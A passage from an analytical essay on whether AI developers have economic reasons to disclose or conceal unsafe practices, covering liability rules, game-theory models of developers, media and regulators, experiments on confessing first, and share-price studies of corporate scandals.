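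Liability changes the comparison between the two disclosure rules only if it is strict, meaning a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, so customers still bear the risk and either disclosure rule may be better. Under strict liability, customers expect full compensation and have no reason to care about the risk, so the two rules work equally well. The company still wants to know the danger because it will have to pay for any harm. If customers can reduce the harm themselves, the company also has a reason to publish bad news. For example, a developer that would have to pay for an agent's intrusions would want to warn a bank to restrict the agent's access.

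Unlike customer pressure, strict liability can also protect third parties, since a court can award damages to people who never bought the product. But it depends on victims learning who harmed them, and it deters less when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

Penalties for hiding information can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must compensate buyers if an investigator finds that it withheld information. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often. Buyers will pay more for a silent seller's product because it comes with a chance of compensation, and this makes silence more attractive to the seller.

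With half of the companies informed, if a company caught hiding its score must pay customers twice what they overpaid, and the chance of being caught is one in four, the score below which informed companies stay silent rises from 41 to 45. Hiding bad news is still profitable because expected damages are only half of the overpayment, but it would be unprofitable if they exceeded the overpayment. Dye also found that higher damages made sellers invest more in quality, because a better product is less likely to produce news worth hiding.

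Few people would pay more for a chatbot subscription for the chance of winning damages, so this effect matters more for investors and for businesses with negotiated contracts. It also disappears if the buyer doesn't receive the money. If a company caught hiding its score instead paid the state a fixed fine, with an expected cost of 5, the threshold would fall from 41.4 to about 36.5.

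## Game models of AI developers, users, journalists and regulators

In Dye's model, an investigator uncovers hidden information with a fixed probability. In practice, someone has to decide whether investigating is worth the effort, and users have to decide whether to act on the findings. Since 2024, a group of researchers, most of them at European universities, has modelled these decisions for AI markets. Their five papers share several authors and much of their design, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent papers would be.

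The papers examine whether outside pressure can make developers build safe products. They don't address whether it makes developers honest, because the developers in these models never decide what to disclose.

### How strategies spread

The models come from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members follow simple strategies and now and then copy someone who earns more. Nobody has to work out the best strategy or know what everyone else is doing. In the most common version, a strategy's share of the population grows when it pays better than average and shrinks when it pays worse. If a share y of developers build safely and the rest do not, then

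rate of change of y = y(1 − y) × (payoff from safe − payoff from unsafe)

The share of safe developers therefore rises whenever safety pays better, and the models differ mainly in what determines those two payoffs.

### A press that users can follow

In the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, each round pairs one user with one developer. A safe product costs the developer an extra c, and the developer earns b if the user adopts its product, safe or not. The user gains g from a safe product and loses h from an unsafe one, where h is larger than g.

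Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two kinds of media. Reliable media investigate the developer and judge it correctly with probability q, which costs the user k. Random media cost nothing and are right half the time. The average payoffs are:

| User's strategy | User, safe product | Developer, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
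| Never adopt | 0 | −c | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopt | g | b − c | −h | b |
| Follow random media | 0.5g | 0.5b − c | −0.5h | 0.5b |
| Follow reliable media | qg − k | qb − c | −(1 − q)h − k | (1 − q)b |

Random media don't discipline anyone, because their followers adopt half of all products whether or not these are safe. Followers of reliable media adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If they make up a share x of users, building safely brings in an extra (2q − 1)bx and costs c. The paper does not give a threshold for x, but one follows from the table. Safe development pays only when

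x > c/((2q − 1)b)

With b = 0.4 and reporting accuracy q = 0.9, about 31% of users must follow reliable media to make safety worthwhile for developers if it costs 0.1, and about 62% if it costs 0.2. Less accurate reporting also raises the required share, to about 62% at q = 0.7 and a safety cost of 0.1. Once q falls below 0.625, safety at that cost isn't worthwhile even if every user follows the reports.

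Users also have to find the reports worth the fee. In one of the paper's settings, g = 0.4, h = 0.8, k = 0.05 and q = 0.9. The table then implies that users do best by following reliable media only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Above 88%, users do better by adopting every product and saving the fee. Below 30%, they do better by adopting none, because even reliable media fail to flag one unsafe product in ten.

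The upper limit explains the cycle that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found. Good reporting makes safety profitable, so most developers become safe. Users then stop paying for reports and adopt whatever product is available. As fewer users check the reports, some developers return to unsafe products, and the resulting harm makes the reports worth buying again. A long period without scandals can therefore weaken the pressure on developers to stay safe.

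Sometimes the market instead collapses, leaving only unsafe products and no users. In the setting above, with safety costing 0.2, this happened in a run that began with 45% of developers safe, while a run that began with half of them safe settled into cycles. The researchers then tried about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies, with safety and reliable media each costing 0.1, and 38.6% of them led to the same collapse.

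Collapse may be less permanent than this figure suggests. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, who occasionally switched strategy at random, the population started with no safe products and no adoption but repeatedly escaped that state. In the calculations for very large populations, however, cooperation broke down when the cost of safety exceeded about 0.25 or the cost of reliable media exceeded about 0.35.

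The paper opens with a case in which public ridicule led Google to adjust its AI search answers in 2024, after one of them suggested putting glue on pizza. Anyone could see that the answer was wrong, so q was close to 1. For an internal safety test, journalists would first have to learn that the test took place.

### Users who trust the regulator

Users may not need to judge developers at all if they can rely on a regulator to do so. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled users who adopt AI or refuse it, developers who comply with safety rules or ignore them, and regulators who enforce the rules or save themselves the expense. Users in the basic version can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, so a developer's sales don't depend on safety and only the fine matters. Safe development pays when

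fine × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who enforce > cost of safety

With a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, developers do better by following the rules only if the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds one third. If 60% of users adopt and half of the regulators enforce, the product is 0.3, so developers do better by ignoring the rules.

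But regulators in the basic version have no reason to enforce, because enforcement costs money and they receive the same funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they have done their job. Larger fines don't help in this version, since no regulator has a reason to impose them.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, which works only while enough developers are unsafe. For example, if every user adopts AI, enforcement lowers a regulator's payoff by 0.5 and each catch brings a net reward of 1.5, then regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers become safer, regulators enforce less, unsafe products return, and the cycle repeats.

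In the second remedy, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules, so a lax regulator loses its funding along with the users. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing even when every developer is safe, provided that more than one user in eight sets this condition. The simulations could then reach full trust, enforcement and safe development. The remedy failed when enforcement cost 5, more than the funding it protected. It could even leave users worse off, because they turned down unsafe products that would still have done them some good.

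This arrangement suits credence goods, since users need to know only whether the regulator does its job. However, the model assumes that the regulator's reputation is public and accurate, and that an enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer. If it caught only one in five, a fine of 1.5 would cost an unsafe developer 0.3 on average, less than the 0.5 it saves on safety, so even full enforcement would not deter it. In the model, the regulator's funding also rises and falls with adoption, which fits a private auditor better than a government agency.

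### When investigating has to pay

Both models take somebody's knowledge for granted. *Media and responsible AI governance* removes part of this assumption by adding a fourth population, commentators, who choose whether to investigate or guess. A correct verdict improves a commentator's reputation and a wrong one damages it. From the payoffs in *Media and responsible AI governance*, investigating is worthwhile when

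share of users who follow × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

Suppose that guesses are wrong half the time and the penalty is 1. If every user follows the commentators and an investigation costs 0.5, any reward makes investigating worthwhile. If only half of the users follow them, the reward must exceed 1. If an investigation costs 5, the reward must exceed 9 even when every user follows them. A company may therefore be able to make investigating unprofitable altogether by making its records harder to obtain.

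In one version of the model, commentators can investigate developers, and those who do are always right, so q = 1 and the earlier threshold becomes c/b. With a safety cost (c) of 0.5 and a gain from adoption (b) of 4, developers do better by developing safely once more than one user in eight follows the reports. Regulators then stop enforcing because they have nothing to gain from it, which leaves no other check on developers if the reporting fails. When the rewards for accuracy were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

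In the other version, commentators investigate regulators. Safe products, enforcement and adoption can then persist together only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety, the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement, and commentators gain on balance from investigating. These conditions are more demanding, but the commentators' task may be easier, because it is usually easier to find out whether an agency carries out inspections than what a developer's internal logs contain.

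### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops the one-off choice between adopting and refusing. Users instead deal with the same developer over ten rounds and can pay to check whether it is safe. In this model, trust means checking less often.

Some users always adopt the product and some never do. A third group checks every round and stops adopting when it finds the product unsafe. A fourth group checks every round until it has seen three safe ones in a row, and after that only a quarter of the time. The last group also checks every round at first, but after three unsafe rounds it stops adopting and checks only a quarter of the time.

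Developers earn 4 in each round in which the user adopts, and safety costs them 0.5 per round. A safe developer facing a user who always checks earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one makes a sale only in the first of the ten rounds, so it averages at most 0.4. If every user is willing to adopt at first and the penalty for unsafe products is 0.1, developers earn more by being safe when at least about 11% of users check. The threshold was 31% in the media model because media reports could be wrong and because safety cost a quarter of the revenue from a sale, compared with an eighth here.

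Keeping even that 11% is difficult. Once developers act safely, users who never check get higher payoffs than those who do, and others copy them. If nobody checks, only the penalty deters unsafe development, and it must exceed the cost of safety to do so.

Bashir and colleagues found three stable outcomes: users reject AI while developers build unsafe products, users adopt unsafe products, or users adopt safe ones. They concluded that the last outcome requires both a penalty above the cost of safety and checking costs low enough for users to bear. Yet in their simulations, developers became fully safe even with a penalty of 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety, when the cost of checking was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, developers swung between safe and unsafe, and at a cost of 1, safety and adoption both collapsed.

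Developers stayed safe at higher checking costs when they and users learned from their own experience instead of copying others. With this kind of learning, safe development persisted at a cost of 1 but disappeared at 2. When users and developers tried a random strategy one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. A few people who keep checking when it no longer seems worthwhile can therefore protect everyone else.

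In this model, a check always shows whether the developer is safe. Bashir and colleagues say that they left out, among other things, incidents being only partly visible, so the model doesn't cover incidents like the Medicare breach.

### Language models in the roles

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the populations of players who copy one another with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In each game, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles of user, developer and regulator. The payoffs were those of Alalawi and colleagues, so developers did better by being safe under the same condition.

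In single-round games where trust depended on the regulator's reputation, the users, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o mostly cooperated, even when enforcement was so expensive that the equations predicted this remedy would fail. Those played by Mistral Large mostly chose distrust, unsafe products and no enforcement, even when enforcement was cheap and the equations predicted success.

Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, whereas cooperation among the players run by Mistral Large dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave players personalities, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator. In those games, both models mostly settled on distrust and unsafe products.

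*Media and responsible AI governance* included a similar exercise with the same two language models. The commentators usually investigated when the reward for accuracy was high, as the equations predict, though each prompt also stated every payoff. Developers built safely more often when commentators investigated developers rather than regulators, but when commentators investigated regulators, the developers' behaviour didn't match the equations. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a language model to choosing a sample of people for an experiment. The two models' results differ on the main remedy, so they are weak evidence of how real users or companies would behave.

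### Harm to outsiders and a small industry

In the media model, an unsafe product harms the person who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that harm to society at large would need a substantially different model. Under the model's payoffs, if the harm falls only on third parties, the user gains g from an unsafe product too. Media reports can then only deter users from adopting something that benefits them, so their best strategy is always to adopt. Nobody follows reliable media, x falls to zero, and developers never gain by choosing safe development. The same applies to catastrophic risks that customers ignore when they choose a product. Users who care about harm to other people would behave as if h were positive, so in these cases the pressure on developers depends entirely on how many such users there are.

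The models also assume many developers. The simulations used 50 or 100, and the equations assume an unlimited number, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. If one of four equal companies abandons safety, the share of safe products drops from 100% to 75% at once. A few executives make that decision, and the models' assumption that developers gradually copy one another describes it poorly.

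Competition among a few AI companies could make public pressure stronger or weaker than the models suggest. Users in the models meet one developer and either accept its product or go without, but real users who read a bad report can switch to a rival. Switching is easier than giving up AI, so a bad report could reduce a company's sales more than the models predict. On the other hand, Alalawi and colleagues note that their model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies, which can increase how much a company loses by spending time on safety.

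### What hiding would change

In all five papers, a developer can be unsafe but can't do anything to avoid discovery. The media model's payoffs make it possible to add that choice. Suppose that reliable media flag 90% of unsafe products and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, as before. A developer with an unsafe product can now spend 0.05 on hiding the problem, which cuts the chance of being flagged from 90% to 30%. With b = 0.4 and a safety cost of 0.1, the developer's profit from users who follow reliable media is:

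| Share of users who follow reliable media | Safe | Unsafe, not hidden | Unsafe, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.028 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 40% | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| 80% | 0.188 | 0.032 | 0.174 |

Other users bring in the same amount whatever the developer does, so the best choice in each row is the one with the largest number. When few users pay attention, the developer is unsafe and doesn't hide it. At 40%, it hides the problem, although it would have built a safe product if hiding weren't an option. Hiding is the best choice when between about 21% and 62% of users follow the reports, and the developer chooses safety only above that range. In this example, a moderate rise in public attention therefore leads the developer to hide unsafe practices before a further rise leads it to build a safe product.

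The result depends heavily on the cost of hiding. If that cost is below 0.02, hiding beats safety even when every user follows reliable media. At 40%, hiding earns 0.018 more than safety, and the media still flag the hidden product 30% of the time, so a cover-up penalty, C, of just over 0.06 per flag would make safety the better choice again. None of the five models includes such a penalty.

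## Experiments and surveys on how people react to silence and admissions

Experiments can measure how large a cover-up penalty people impose and whether they hold silence against anyone at all. Most use students as subjects and invented companies, doctors or politicians as wrongdoers. They suggest that people are lenient towards silence until the wrongdoing comes out, and that they then often think worse of a wrongdoer exposed by others than of one who confessed.

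### Reading silence

The theory of unraveling predicts that companies will disclose everything, but only if customers assume the worst about a company that says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender decided whether to disclose information and a receiver then acted on the information or its absence. Senders disclosed favorable information but, contrary to the theory, withheld unfavorable information.

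Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders withheld more or less depending on how they expected receivers to act, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, so staying silent was a reasonable choice for senders with bad news. A company with a communications department is probably at least as good as a laboratory volunteer at predicting how people will react to silence.

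The safety scores from the earlier sketches can show how much a few trusting customers matter. Scores again run evenly from 0 to 100, publishing is free, and everyone knows that every company has a score. Suppose that a share n of customers ignore silence and value a silent company at 50, while the rest correctly work out the average of the silent companies, T/2. If a silent company is worth the average of these estimates, the score T below which companies stay silent satisfies

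T = 50n + (1 − n)T/2

which gives T = 100n/(1 + n). With no trusting customers, T is 0 and unraveling is complete. If one customer in ten ignores silence, companies scoring below 9 keep quiet. If a quarter do, the threshold is 20, and if half do, it is 33.

Receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. People who repeatedly learn what senders withheld can come to distrust silence, but AI users seldom find out which results a system card left out. The game was also an easier test than the one users face, because its receivers knew that the sender had something to disclose, and users often don't know this about a developer.

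### Confessing first

Trial lawyers have long advised clients to bring up damaging facts themselves, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) quotes a manual on the reason, "If you don't divulge the information, your opponent will, with twice the impact". In experiments from 1993, people who read about a criminal trial found a defendant more credible and less guilty when he had revealed the damaging evidence himself than when the prosecutor had. The manual's advice assumes that the other side already has the information, so it is almost certain to come out. When an AI company has an unexplained entry in its logs, outsiders usually don't know about it, so exposure is less certain.

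Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, suggest two reasons why the tactic of volunteering bad news works. First, audiences expect organisations to speak in their own interest, so a company that volunteers bad news seems honest. Second, when an outsider reveals the news, people may infer that the company was hiding it and must have thought it serious enough to risk doing so. Exposure seems to prompt this inference, which receivers in the laboratory game often failed to make from silence alone.

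In the first experiment, 65 Dutch students read a news article about a fictional drug company whose cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. In one version, the company announced the side effect at a press conference, while in the other, an outside agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free CD-ROM with a health check made by the same company. Of the 34 who read about the company's own announcement, 20 ordered it (59%), compared with 4 of the 31 who read about the agency's discovery (13%).

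The gap of 46 percentage points is a very rough measure of C, the cover-up penalty, because the experiment had so few students. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 to 66 points. The experiment had no group that read about the company without the side effect, so it does not measure D, the loss from disclosure. But D can be at most 41 points, which is the drop if every student would have ordered the disc without the bad news. In that case, exposure by the agency reduced orders by 87 points in total. If hiding brings no other benefit (B = 0), the company does better by disclosing whenever p, the chance of exposure, is above 41/87, or 47%. If 70% of students would have ordered the disc without the bad news, D is 11 and the total loss after exposure is 57, so the company does better by disclosing when p is above 19%.

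A penalty of that size would matter to a company that expected a leak, but much less to one whose secret was recorded only in its own logs. D may also be smaller than these figures suggest. Fennis and Stroebe describe a 1992 study in which people read about a politician seeking re-election. When he revealed a scandal himself, they were almost as willing to vote for him as when they read of no scandal, so D was close to zero.

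The next two experiments also varied the company's reputation, and confessing helped only companies that already had a bad one. For well-regarded companies, it made no difference who revealed the problem. Taken literally, this means that C is zero for them, so p(D + C) can never exceed D + B, however likely exposure is, and a trusted company would have no selfish reason to confess. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model of product quality, when buyers learn through bad news, firms with good reputations have the strongest incentive to behave well. A good reputation may therefore strengthen the incentive to behave well but weaken the incentive to confess. However, each of these experiments divided about 70 students among four conditions and could easily have missed a moderate penalty.

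Larger samples show a smaller benefit from confessing first. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) combined six of their own experiments, including those that had not worked well individually, with a total of 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students. Students read about either a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor or a doctor whose patient suffered after poor care. Confessing first improved ratings of trustworthiness by r = 0.13, credibility by 0.09 and expertise by 0.08. On this scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship.

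In the main experiment, 201 students rated the politician's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 3.76 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself, a gain of about one point (r = 0.14). Both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 5.

All of these comparisons probably understate C for a proven cover-up. The drug agency and the oversight committee reveal a problem, but readers aren't told that the wrongdoer knew about it and kept quiet. As Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues point out, when a third party exposes a problem, people can't tell whether the silence was deliberate. Internal emails showing that managers had discussed the problem for months would remove that doubt. On the other hand, the students gave their ratings straight after reading, and they gave up nothing by rating a company poorly. Someone who rates a company a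 point lower may still renew a subscription.

### What an admission has to contain

Nguyen and colleagues ran four studies that varied how much detail a confession contained. Very specific confessions protected both the wrongdoer's reputation for honesty and people's overall opinion of him. General and moderately specific confessions had no measurable effect on overall opinion and at best weakly protected his reputation for honesty. A developer should therefore gain little from a notice that "some systems behaved unexpectedly", and journalists can still use it as a lead.

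Explaining what led to the confession also helps. In the experiment with the politician, trustworthiness rose from 4.75 to 5.63 when he said why he had come forward, and to 5.73 when he described the investigation that had found the donation. Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one. Across all six experiments, the gain from an explanation was smaller than the gain from confessing. The paper reports an r of 0.13 for both effects, but the test statistic for the explanation is about half as large, so the explanation's effect was probably nearer 0.07.

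This finding is also a reason for concern, because people trusted the politician more even though his explanations contained no new facts about the donation. A developer could similarly publish a moving account of its decision to be open, and of the engineers who worked through the weekend, but leave out how many systems its agents had entered. D would then fall even though the public had learned little.

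Audiences notice motives, at least when something draws their attention to them. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that confessing first worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) began with written answers from 286 Koreans, some of whom regarded self-disclosure as a selfish tactic. A company that publishes an incident report an hour before a newspaper breaks the story will probably look more calculating than one that publishes when no story is expected.

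Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2018 study by Krylova and colleagues, in which confessors seemed more credible when a third party would have been unlikely to find out. If that holds for companies, confessing does the least harm to a company in the cases where hiding is most tempting. At p = 0.2 and B = 0, for example, halving D from 10 to 5 would also halve the C needed to make disclosure the better choice, from 40 to 20. But the public has to know that the secret was unlikely to come out, and a company would find it hard to say so without sounding pleased with itself. In the Medicare case, it emerged only under questioning at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have stayed hidden.

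*Companies Fare Worse When the Press Exposes Their Problems Before They Do* (Dissent, 2016) summarises research by Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere in which later critical reports did less damage if the organisation had disclosed the problem first. This is useful to AI companies because outsiders often criticise their incident reports in detail.

A company's admission may affect investors as well as customers. *How to tell the crisis* (2025) studied companies that reported their own legal violations. Confessing affected how serious people thought the violation was and how angry it made them, and through these, whether they would invest. The effect depended on the company's record of social responsibility. Companies also try to limit anger and perceived seriousness when they play down an incident, so an admission may work partly by making the wrongdoing look smaller.

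### When the product is AI

Research on failures of AI products is closer to the case of a model that breaks into a government website than scenarios about a headache pill or a prohibited donation are. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that after one AI system fails, consumers lose trust in other AI systems too, and that they blame a company more if it had overstated what its AI could do.

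The loss of trust in other systems corresponds to the shared blame in Tirole's model, so when a developer admits a problem, its rivals bear part of the damage. Because people blame companies for overstatement, both D and C depend on what a company said earlier. If people react the same way to claims about safety, a developer that has advertised its safeguards as the best in the industry has more to lose from admitting a failure, and so more reason to conceal it. However, De Freitas deals with failures that people can see, and consumers may care less about a failed internal test.

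*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested how warnings about chatbots' responses affect users' trust. Participants installed an extension that checked their usual chatbot conversations for worrying responses. In the first week it only recorded these responses, and in the second it also displayed warnings. Afterwards, participants thought the chatbots' answers were less correct than before, but their general trust in chatbots had not changed.

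The study compared the same people's answers in two different weeks, so something other than the warnings may have affected them. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects information alone to produce pressure. The warnings concerned users' own conversations and arrived at the moment of use, which makes them much harder to ignore than a news report about a developer's conduct towards strangers.

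Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the whole AI industry seem unsafe by repeatedly raising the subject of safety. According to Gioino, airlines had learned to avoid this by the 1930s, when they kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because each might remind people of a crash. Amodei himself blames the public's dislike of AI on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised.

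If Gioino is right, D is larger for AI companies than the experiments imply. But the airline comparison mostly concerns advertising. Pan Am spent the 1980s assuring passengers that it was secure, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie. That is a reason not to boast about safety, which is different from admitting a particular failure. Gioino also grants that engineers, investors and business customers take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence. A developer would lose the most money if its business customers left, so candour may do it less harm than general opinion suggests.

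### What trust is worth

Lower trust costs a company money only if it changes what people buy. The most direct test would offer people a choice between two AI products, one independently audited and more expensive, and record which they choose. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) provides less direct evidence by asking people what they would pay for AI agents to handle various parts of their lives. The highest median was $8.99 a month, for help with professional work. The median was $5 for personal finance and physical health, and $2 for emotional support.

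People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee, with each additional unit of trust multiplying the odds by 1.52. Among those who would pay, trust had no clear relationship with the amount.

Suppose half of the public would pay for a service, and an exposed cover-up lowers everyone's trust by one unit. If the relationship between trust and willingness to pay is causal, the share willing to pay falls from 50% to about 40%, so the company loses a fifth of its potential customers. This corresponds to f = 0.2 in the earlier reputation example, where deterrence required a margin five times the saving from cheating.

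This estimate could be too high or too low. People who trust AI may differ from others in ways that also make them willing to pay, such as enjoying new technology, so a scandal might drive away fewer than a fifth. But a serious scandal might also lower trust by more than one unit. The survey measured trust in AI rather than in a particular developer, so it can't show how many customers would move to a rival, which is the easier form of exit. Respondents didn't have to spend any money. They also weren't choosing between a safer agent and a cheaper one, so the figures don't show how much they would pay for safety.

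### Distrust alongside use

American polls from 2026 show widespread distrust of AI. According to Gioino, a Quinnipiac poll found that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use keeps rising. Gallup found that almost half of adults under 30 consider AI more harmful than helpful, a much larger share than a year earlier. It also found that people had become less trusting of how businesses use AI, after two years in which their trust had grown. Axios cites another Gallup finding that 22% of Generation Z are excited about AI.

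These numbers are weak evidence of what people think about concealment. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and checks its answers might say that she trusts AI "sometimes", and someone who thinks AI does more harm than good may have jobs or schoolwork in mind. Neither answer shows whether the person believes that developers hide what they know about risks. Even someone who believes this in general may infer nothing from a gap in one company's system card.

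Public distrust of AI could make developers either more or less willing to admit unsafe practices. In Fennis and Stroebe's experiments, confession helped the companies with a poor reputation, so AI developers may gain more from confessing than well-liked firms do. But people who expect little of any AI company and use AI products anyway have less trust to lose when a developer is caught. To find out which effect is stronger, pollsters would have to question the same people about a particular developer before and after an exposure, and ask whether they had stopped using its products.

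## What exposed misconduct has cost companies in other industries

Students lose nothing when they give an invented drug company a low rating. When a real company is caught, its shareholders can lose billions in a day, and since the 1980s economists have used share prices to estimate how much of that loss comes from damaged trust. Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies whose misconduct became public, so it indicates how large the penalties D and C can be but is little help in estimating p, the chance of being caught.

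### From share price to reputational penalty

A company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn. If news of misconduct makes them expect fewer customers, more expensive loans or a large fine, the price falls at once, long before those losses appear in the accounts. An event study measures that fall. The researcher estimates how the share price would have moved without the news, usually from how it followed the market over the previous year, and attributes the rest of the movement to the news.

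Suppose a company is worth £10 billion and its shares normally move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. On the day a scandal breaks, the market rises by 1% and the shares fall by 3%. That is 4.2 percentage points worse than expected, so the news has cost shareholders £420 million. If the company must pay £60 million in fines, £80 million in damages and £30 million for repairs, the remaining £250 million is the reputational penalty, which is the amount investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers will treat it less favourably.

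Since the reputational penalty is a remainder, any mistake in the other figures also makes it wrong. If investors expected a larger fine than the company eventually paid, the difference counts as lost reputation. So does the time managers spend dealing with investigators. The method also misses whatever investors had already guessed from rumours.

### False accounts

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases in which American authorities acted against companies for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. News of such a case tends to come out in stages over several years, so the study added up the abnormal share price changes on each day with an announcement. The 384 companies with complete data lost 38% of their market value on average, and $152.5 billion in total.

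Part of that fall only corrected share prices that the companies had inflated by overstating their assets. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the companies' later write-offs and found that it made up 24.5% of the loss. Fines and shareholder settlements made up another 8.8%. The remaining two-thirds was the reputational penalty, about seven and a half times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus 36 cents to legal penalties and $2.71 to reputational damage.

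The correction for overpricing is the least certain of these estimates, but only a large error in it would change the result. When Karpoff and colleagues recalculated it with price multiples 50% higher, the reputational penalty was still more than five times the legal penalties. A few very large companies account for much of the totals, since the average loss was $397 million and the median was $21 million.

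A rough comparison in the same study gives no sign that investors punish companies more when somebody else breaks the news. In 179 cases where the first news was the company's own disclosure of an accounting irregularity, its shares fell by an average of 25.5% that day. The average fall was 21.6% in a mixed group of 74 cases, where the first news included whistleblowers' charges, investigations by other agencies and late filings.

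This comparison is far from perfect. Companies may have confessed to the worst problems, or only when an auditor forced them to. Even those that confessed had hidden something by publishing false accounts, and the 25.5% probably includes some penalty for that. But these figures show no sign of the large gap between confession and exposure found among the Dutch students who read about the drug company.

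### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Companies that pollute appear to be punished less. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. Companies with larger penalties lost more. Investors apparently expected the companies to pay the legal penalties and keep their customers.

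A research summary by the asset manager Mirova, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, describes a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of which had documented fines. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that there was no significant reputational penalty on average. They found the same in more recent cases, where share prices fell less.

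People who live downstream from a factory usually don't buy from it, which would explain why polluters keep their customers. But pollution differs from accounting fraud in many other ways. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared more similar cases. The listed companies they studied were mostly financial firms, and the same two British authorities had disciplined them all. Until 2011, these authorities normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day. Investors therefore didn't have to guess the legal penalties when they learned of the misconduct.

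Armour and colleagues began with 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to early 2011. They dropped cases against individuals and unlisted companies, cases that had leaked, and cases where other news could have moved the shares. That left 40. In 26 of them the company had wronged its customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable mortgage policies. In the other 14 it had wronged third parties, for instance by neglecting checks against money laundering. As a share of the company's market value, the average effects were:

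| | Customers or investors wronged | Third parties wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None (−0.43%) |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational penalty was 1.41% of market value, about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation combined. The companies that wronged third parties paid larger fines relative to their size, but their share prices did not fall.

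A company that has to stop selling an unsuitable product also loses the profit on it, and that loss could be mistaken for damage to its reputation. To check for this, Armour and colleagues separated misconduct that clearly raised profits from misconduct that didn't, such as failing to protect clients' confidential information. Shareholders lost about as much in both groups, so lost profits do not seem to explain the shareholders' losses.

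But fourteen cases is a small sample, and the reported test statistic implies that the average reputational penalty for wronging third parties could plausibly have been as high as 1.8%. Half of the cases were failures to report transactions properly, which have no visible victims and would upset fewer people than an intrusion into a hospital's computers. The environmental studies are better evidence on this point because they cover many more cases and pollution often has visible victims.

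Other research mostly agrees. Karpoff and colleagues cite earlier studies that found reputational losses after false advertising, product recalls and air disasters, all of which harm customers. But Armour and colleagues mention a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller losses than such studies usually report. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties, since nobody else will penalize the company.

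Six of the 26 cases of harm to customers or investors concerned companies' announcements to the stock market, such as one that came too late. Investors count as victims here because they traded without information the company had. A listed company that hides harm to strangers can wrong its shareholders in the same way, and may then face a reputational penalty that the original harm would not have brought.

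### How much misconduct comes to light

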